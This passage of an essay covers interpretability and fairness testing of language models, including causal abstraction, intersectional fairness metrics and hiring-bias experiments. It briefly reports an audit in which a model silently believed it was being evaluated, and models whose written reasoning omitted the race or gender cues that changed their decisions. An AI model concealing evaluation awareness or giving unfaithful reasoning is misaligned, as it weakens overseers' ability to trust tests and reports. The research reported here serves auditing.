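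The causal models in these experiments are much smaller than a grammar. Those for contradictory sentences and for names each have a single intermediate variable, and the position of an answer in a list is also one variable. A grammar for even a modest part of English would need many categories, and many rules that can apply inside one another to any depth. Researchers would have to locate each additional variable in the network and check that the variables still work when several change at once. Success with one variable in one type of sentence falls far short of explaining how a network understands sentences in general.

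### The change of priorities at the large laboratories

Even teams that once sought complete accounts of what networks compute now give them less priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

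Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, and the answer often depends on what a model was representing when it acted. A partial account can answer such a question, and a complete one may take too long or never be achieved.

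*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates internal states into ordinary language. One model learns to describe a state in words, and another learns to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must preserve much of the information in the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

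The tool needs no causal model and can be used on any topic, so it covers far more than the swaps described above, but its results are less definite. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards true descriptions. Even a true description of what a state contains does not show whether the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings by other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

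### Whether causal understanding can give a guarantee

Potts hoped in his 2023 lecture that understanding causal mechanisms would provide the guarantees that behavioural tests cannot. An exact causal abstraction would do so. It covers pairs in which the base and the source are the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer must match the causal model's. Therefore, if the causal model is right about every input, the network is too.

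But this also means that testing swaps cannot be a shortcut. Checking all the adding network's answers takes 1,000 runs, one for each possible input, while checking every swap takes a million. Sampling swaps follows the same statistics as sampling ordinary tests, so 3,000 random swaps without a disagreement would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.1 per cent. IIT has a similar gap. Geiger and colleagues prove that the causal model is an abstraction of the network if the training error is zero over all pairs of inputs, but they do not expect the error to reach zero.

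A guarantee would therefore require a proof, based on the network's weights, that the later layers treat a state the same way whatever input produced it. Swaps can help researchers work out what to prove. No such proof exists for large language models, and the result with digit labels suggests that the simplest version of the claim may often be false.

Potts can more realistically hope for better evidence than for certainty. In the apple pie example, a researcher could copy the state for "a mean apple pie" from the sentence about the bakery into the sentence about "she". If the label changed to positive, the later layers could use the phrase correctly, and the fault would lie in how the classifier represents it after "she". If the label stayed negative, the researcher would look at how the classifier combines the phrase with its subject. Either result would help with a repair and suggest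 which sentences to test next. The researcher would still have to run the classifier to find out how it labels "My uncle sells a mean apple pie".

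## Fairness claims as claims about unseen combinations

A common test for bias in a language system changes only a name or a group term in the input and compares the outputs. Replacing "the bakery" with "she" in Potts's apple pie sentence is the same kind of change. If the output changes when the term should make no difference, the system has failed a test of systematicity, and when the term refers to a group of people, the failure is also a matter of fairness.

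*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) ran such tests on classifiers that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2 per cent. Words like "gay" occurred relatively often in the toxic comments it had trained on.

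Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, starts from a list of identity terms. For each comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of versions in which one term from the list replaces another. A classifier f satisfies the criterion with tolerance ε if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x)

They compared three ways of meeting it, using 35 identity terms in training and keeping others for testing. The table shows the average difference between the scores of a short, non-toxic comment and its swapped versions.

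| Training method | Terms used in training | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Replace every listed term with one neutral marker | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Add swapped copies to the training data | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalise differences between swapped copies | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost closed the gap for the 35 terms used in training but reduced it by only a sixth for the others. The classifier learned to ignore particular words, and this barely carried over to other words of the same kind. This resembles the failure of the SCAN networks with "jump". An auditor who tested only the training terms would have approved the classifier.

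### Changing a word and changing a life

Counterfactual token fairness compares two texts. Under causal counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, including any effects that belonging to that group would have had on their life.

Suppose a Black applicant went to Morehouse College, where most students are Black. A substitution test replaces the name on his CV with one more common among white men and leaves the college unchanged. The causal comparison also changes the college, because he might have gone to a different one had he been white. A model that ignores names but responds to colleges can pass the substitution test and fail the causal comparison.

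The causal version requires a model of how group membership affects the rest of a person's life. Garg and colleagues point out that most machine learning problems lack one, and that some social scientists doubt whether anyone can sensibly vary a person's race in this way. Substitution tests avoid the difficulty by changing only the text, but they establish less.

Sometimes the output should change when the identity term does. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", and a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it mentions "white power" instead. A medical system should answer a question about prostate screening differently for a man and a woman. The penalty made the toxicity classifier worse at such distinctions. Among toxic comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 that the ordinary classifier had got right, including 27 whose toxicity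 depended on the particular term. It correctly classified 20 that the ordinary classifier had got wrong, but the toxicity of these did not depend on the term.

A systematic model must therefore respond to group terms in the right cases, just as it must interpret "mean" differently before "landlord" and "apple pie". People have to decide which cases those are before they can score the test.

### Equal for each attribute but not for the combination

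Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from four groups and selects the following shares for interview:

| | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can select white women and Black men at a rate 20 percentage points lower than white men and Black women, even though separate audits by sex and by race find equal selection rates. Groups defined by several attributes at once are called intersectional.

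United States regulations include a guideline, the 80 per cent rule, that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as evidence of discrimination. Each attribute passes this test by itself, but the combinations fail because 40 is 67 per cent of 60. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, turn the rule into a measure called differential fairness. For every outcome and every pair of groups, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities of that outcome. The largest value is the system's unfairness, ε, which is 0 for complete equality and ln(60/40), or about 0.41, for this employer.

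Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for the combinations is never smaller than ε for any single attribute. For example, the selection rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, so it lies between them. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves the same for other common measures and gives counterexamples to the converse. An audit of all the combinations therefore also covers the single attributes, but the reverse is not true.

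Comparing groups on a single attribute can even mislead about which group is favoured. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a university admits gender A more often than gender B within each of two races (93.1 against 86.7 per cent, and 73.0 against 68.8 per cent). Overall, it admits B more often (82.6 against 78.0 per cent), because three quarters of the A applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rates.

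The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each have only 50 values and 1,125 pairs of values, but they define 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 groups. Most of these groups would be empty in a service with a million users. An empty group has no selection rate, though an auditor can still write a CV for an imaginary member and run a substitution test. Running 3,000 tests per group would take about 29 billion in all. A claim that a model is fair to all the groups is therefore a claim about combinations that nobody has tested.

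### Bounds from single attributes

Without further assumptions, we may learn almost nothing about combinations of attributes from results for single attributes. Suppose there are equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and a model selects 50 per cent of each sex and each race. If it selects a fraction r of white men, it must select 1 − r of white women and of Black men, and r of Black women. Any r from 0 to 1 fits, so the gap between groups could be anything from zero to 100 percentage points.

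Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, prove that the unfairness for combinations of attributes, measured as a log ratio, is at most the sum of the unfairness for each attribute. The proof assumes that the attributes are statistically independent both in the population and among people who receive the same prediction.

The employer in the table meets the first condition but not the second. White men make up 30 per cent of the people selected, whereas independence would require 25 per cent. The bound would be zero, but the true value is 0.41.

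For a yes-or-no decision, the two conditions can hold together only if at most one attribute affects the selection rate. Suppose another employer selects half of all applicants, including 60 per cent of men and 60 per cent of white people. The conditions would imply that it selects 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 72 per cent of white men and rejects 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 32 per cent of them, but these rates add up to 104 per cent.

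Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound that does not require independence, but it allows exceptions and grows as the attributes become more dependent. For the employer in the table, it guarantees that in at least 90 per cent of random comparisons one group's probability is no more than 5.9 times the other's. The largest actual ratio is 1.5. They acknowledge that their bounds are not very effective in practice.

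Another approach, statistical parity subgroup fairness, gives small groups less weight by multiplying each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues object that this hides harm to minorities. If a system selects 80 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of a minority, the measure is 0.175 when the minority is half the population but only 0.007 when it is 1 per cent. Differential fairness is 2.08 in both cases. A low score on the weighted measure is therefore weak evidence of how any small group is treated.

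### Adding an attribute to an existing test

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of mentioning more than one attribute in a fairness test. Its benchmark, ComFair, adds attributes to items from existing tests, for example by changing "female employee" to "older female employee". It contains 479,066 new items, each paired with an original that has the same correct answer.

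In one original item, a college counsellor advises a man and a woman. The woman is good at science and wants to study mathematics, while the man wants to switch to film. A model correctly answered that the woman wanted a scientific subject. When the item was changed to describe both people as Asian, the model chose the man.

The table shows F1 scores (from 0 to 1) for four of the ten models on judging whether a text about gender contains bias. The last two columns show how often adding "Black" changed an answer.

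| Model | Original F1 | With "White" | With "Black" | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.641 | 33.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.700 | 0.801 | 17.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 29.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the first three models, many answers changed, some from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct, but the overall score shows only the net change. Llama's score rose with "Black", although more than a quarter of its correct answers became wrong. A model could match Qwen3 8B's apparently perfect stability by calling every text biased.

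The changes don't seem to come merely from adding a word. In the developers' test on another task, which asks for the less biased option, adding "standing" in the same position changed the average F1 of five models by −0.008, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black".

Some of the changes may not be mistakes. A hostile sentence about a woman may be more obviously prejudiced when it is about a Black woman, so a model might have good reason to answer differently. Experts checked a tenth of the items and approved 93.5 per cent of those, which leaves some faulty pairs. The results for free text are weaker evidence still, because they depend on a model's ratings of bias. The developers give ratings from two judges for six models, and for four of those models the ratings conflict on whether adding "Black" made the text more or less biased.

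Rankings of the ten models also changed when the test items had more attributes. A buyer who chose the model that was least biased on a single-attribute test might have chosen a different one based on the extended test. But ComFair's items are artificial, so they cannot show how often such errors harm people in real use.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) used questions that combined two attributes, such as race and gender. In one, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator, and the model is asked who was trying to buy drugs. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. In the other version, the text states that it was the woman.

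Five of the six models nearly always declined to guess when asked ambiguous questions about race and gender. Declining is the right answer, but it leaves fairness measures with almost nothing to compare, because a model that declines treats all groups alike and its answers don't show how it would treat them if it had to choose.

When the text did contain the answer, all six models were more accurate on questions about race and social class if the correct answer fitted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 80 per cent on these questions and 67 per cent on those where the answer went against a stereotype. On questions about race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for five models. However, the six accuracy figures for answers against the stereotype are identical to six scores for a different measure of bias. One set may be a copying error, so the reversal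 needs confirmation.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Many substitution tests insert different words into fixed sentence templates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, note that templates give precise control but contain less variety than natural language. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier tests without changing their meaning, and found that the measured bias could change considerably. A template test can therefore have the same weakness as the models it examines, because its result can depend on wording that should not matter.

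Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much the rest of a prompt can matter. They asked models whether to interview job applicants, using real CVs with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. In simple prompts, these instructions kept the differences in interview rates close to zero.

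The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the difference, but telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. The largest gap across the tests was 12 points.

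No one could have predicted these results by testing the anti-bias instruction, the company description and the request for reasoning separately. The claim that an instruction prevents bias is also a claim about new combinations of the parts of a prompt.

The direction of the bias was much more consistent. Whenever it appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. In the 63 CVs examined where Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

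Karvonen and Marks also changed the internal states of four open-weight models. They used short artificial scenarios to find one direction in the states that distinguished Black from white people, and another that distinguished men from women. They then moved every state to the midpoint along both directions while the model read the real CVs. With this change, the differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap had been 11 points with the instructions alone.

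The edit also reduced bias when a college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using names and explicit descriptions. It therefore generalised to a new kind of clue, whereas the toxicity penalty barely generalised to new words. The edit slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

These results are good evidence for the tested models and prompts, but the edit removes only information along two directions. The researchers measured race and gender separately and compared only two groups for each. A model could still treat Black women differently than the separate results suggest.

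### Groups withheld from training

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested unseen combinations directly in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. They trained a model to generate chest X-rays for patients of a given age, sex and race. The training data for diagnostic systems often includes few patients from some groups, and such images could supplement it. In the main dataset, the rarest combinations had 47 to 92 images.

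The researchers withheld 16 combinations of age, sex and race from the training data, in two sets of eight. One was Asian men over 80, though the data still included older patients, men and Asian patients in other combinations. CompDiff represents age, sex and race separately before combining them. Two comparison models process the patient's description as ordinary text, and one of them, FairDiffusion, also adjusts its training to balance results across groups.

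The team trained each model three times on each set and measured how far its images were from real ones. CompDiff had the smallest average distance for all 16 groups. Its distance was on average 2.36 lower than the plain text model's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.02 to 3.71. It was 1.25 lower than FairDiffusion's, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 2.57, so the two may not differ. Two radiologists rated the realism of the images almost equally, at 4.17 out of 5 for CompDiff and 4.13 for FairDiffusion.

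The trial was also less strict than it sounds, because the researchers used real images from the withheld groups to decide which version of each model to keep. Those groups therefore influenced the result, even though no model trained on them.

Further experiments suggest that the model works on the withheld groups because it represents the attributes separately. When the researchers merged the three attributes into one representation, a classifier identified the sex of the patients in the images no better than chance. When they kept the attributes separate but combined them with a more generic component, the model still worked on the withheld groups.

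Generated images may also help auditors with groups that are too small to test. The researchers estimated a diagnostic system's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, 51 real images gave 0.878, while a larger real sample gave 0.783. CompDiff's generated images gave 0.777, close to the larger sample's result. But in the largest groups, real test images gave better estimates than generated ones. CompDiff had also seen some patients from each group. Without real images of a group, auditors could not check the estimate.

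Ibrahim and colleagues warn that matching a requested race does not establish fairness, because the features that a classifier associates with race may come from the hospital, the equipment or patterns of treatment.

### Equal outputs and just decisions

A model can be both systematic and unfair. If the hiring models had favoured the same groups in every prompt, they would have been more systematic but no fairer.

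Equal outputs can also be wrong. When Garg and colleagues replaced identity terms with a neutral marker, the score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, but the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The classifier satisfied the criterion because it scored both comments equally, but a website with a cut-off of 0.5 would now remove two harmless comments instead of one.

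People can also agree on every output of a model but disagree about whether it is fair, because they disagree about what justice requires. On one view, a decision is fair if it depends only on merit or risk, even if groups then receive different outcomes. Foulds and colleagues reply that poverty and discrimination affect the usual measures of merit. A university could admit students using a model that accurately predicts who will get good grades and still be unfair.

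Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues went further in 2019, arguing that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment, and not of the tools within them. Suppose two employers use the same model to score CVs. One automatically rejects everyone below a certain score and allows no appeal. The other reads every CV and uses the scores only to decide the order. Any test of the model would give the same result for both employers, but a rejected applicant has a much stronger complaint against the first.

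This view is right that testing outputs cannot establish that a hiring process is fair, but such tests can still reveal faults. If changing a name changes the decision even though the employer told the model to ignore race, the process has a fault, whatever its other merits. Even someone who favours preferences for disadvantaged groups would want people to adopt them openly, not introduce them by accident through a company description.

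### A fairness claim that evidence could support

"Our hiring model is fair" does not specify the groups, the kind of equality or the conditions of use. An employer with suitable evidence could instead write:

> We tested version 3 of the model in October 2026 on 3,000 randomly chosen applications for our software jobs, using the full prompt we use in practice. We tested each application under four names, one each typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The decision depended on the name for 41 applications (1.4 per cent). The model recommended between 21.2 and 21.9 per cent of applications for interview for each group of names. We did not test other groups, or other clues to race, such as colleges. A recruiter reads every application the model rejects.

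This claim covers combinations of race and gender, not just each attribute separately. It includes how often individual decisions changed as well as the overall rates, and it describes what happens after the model's decision so that readers can judge the process as well as the model. The employer would have to rerun the test if it rewrote the company description in the prompt.
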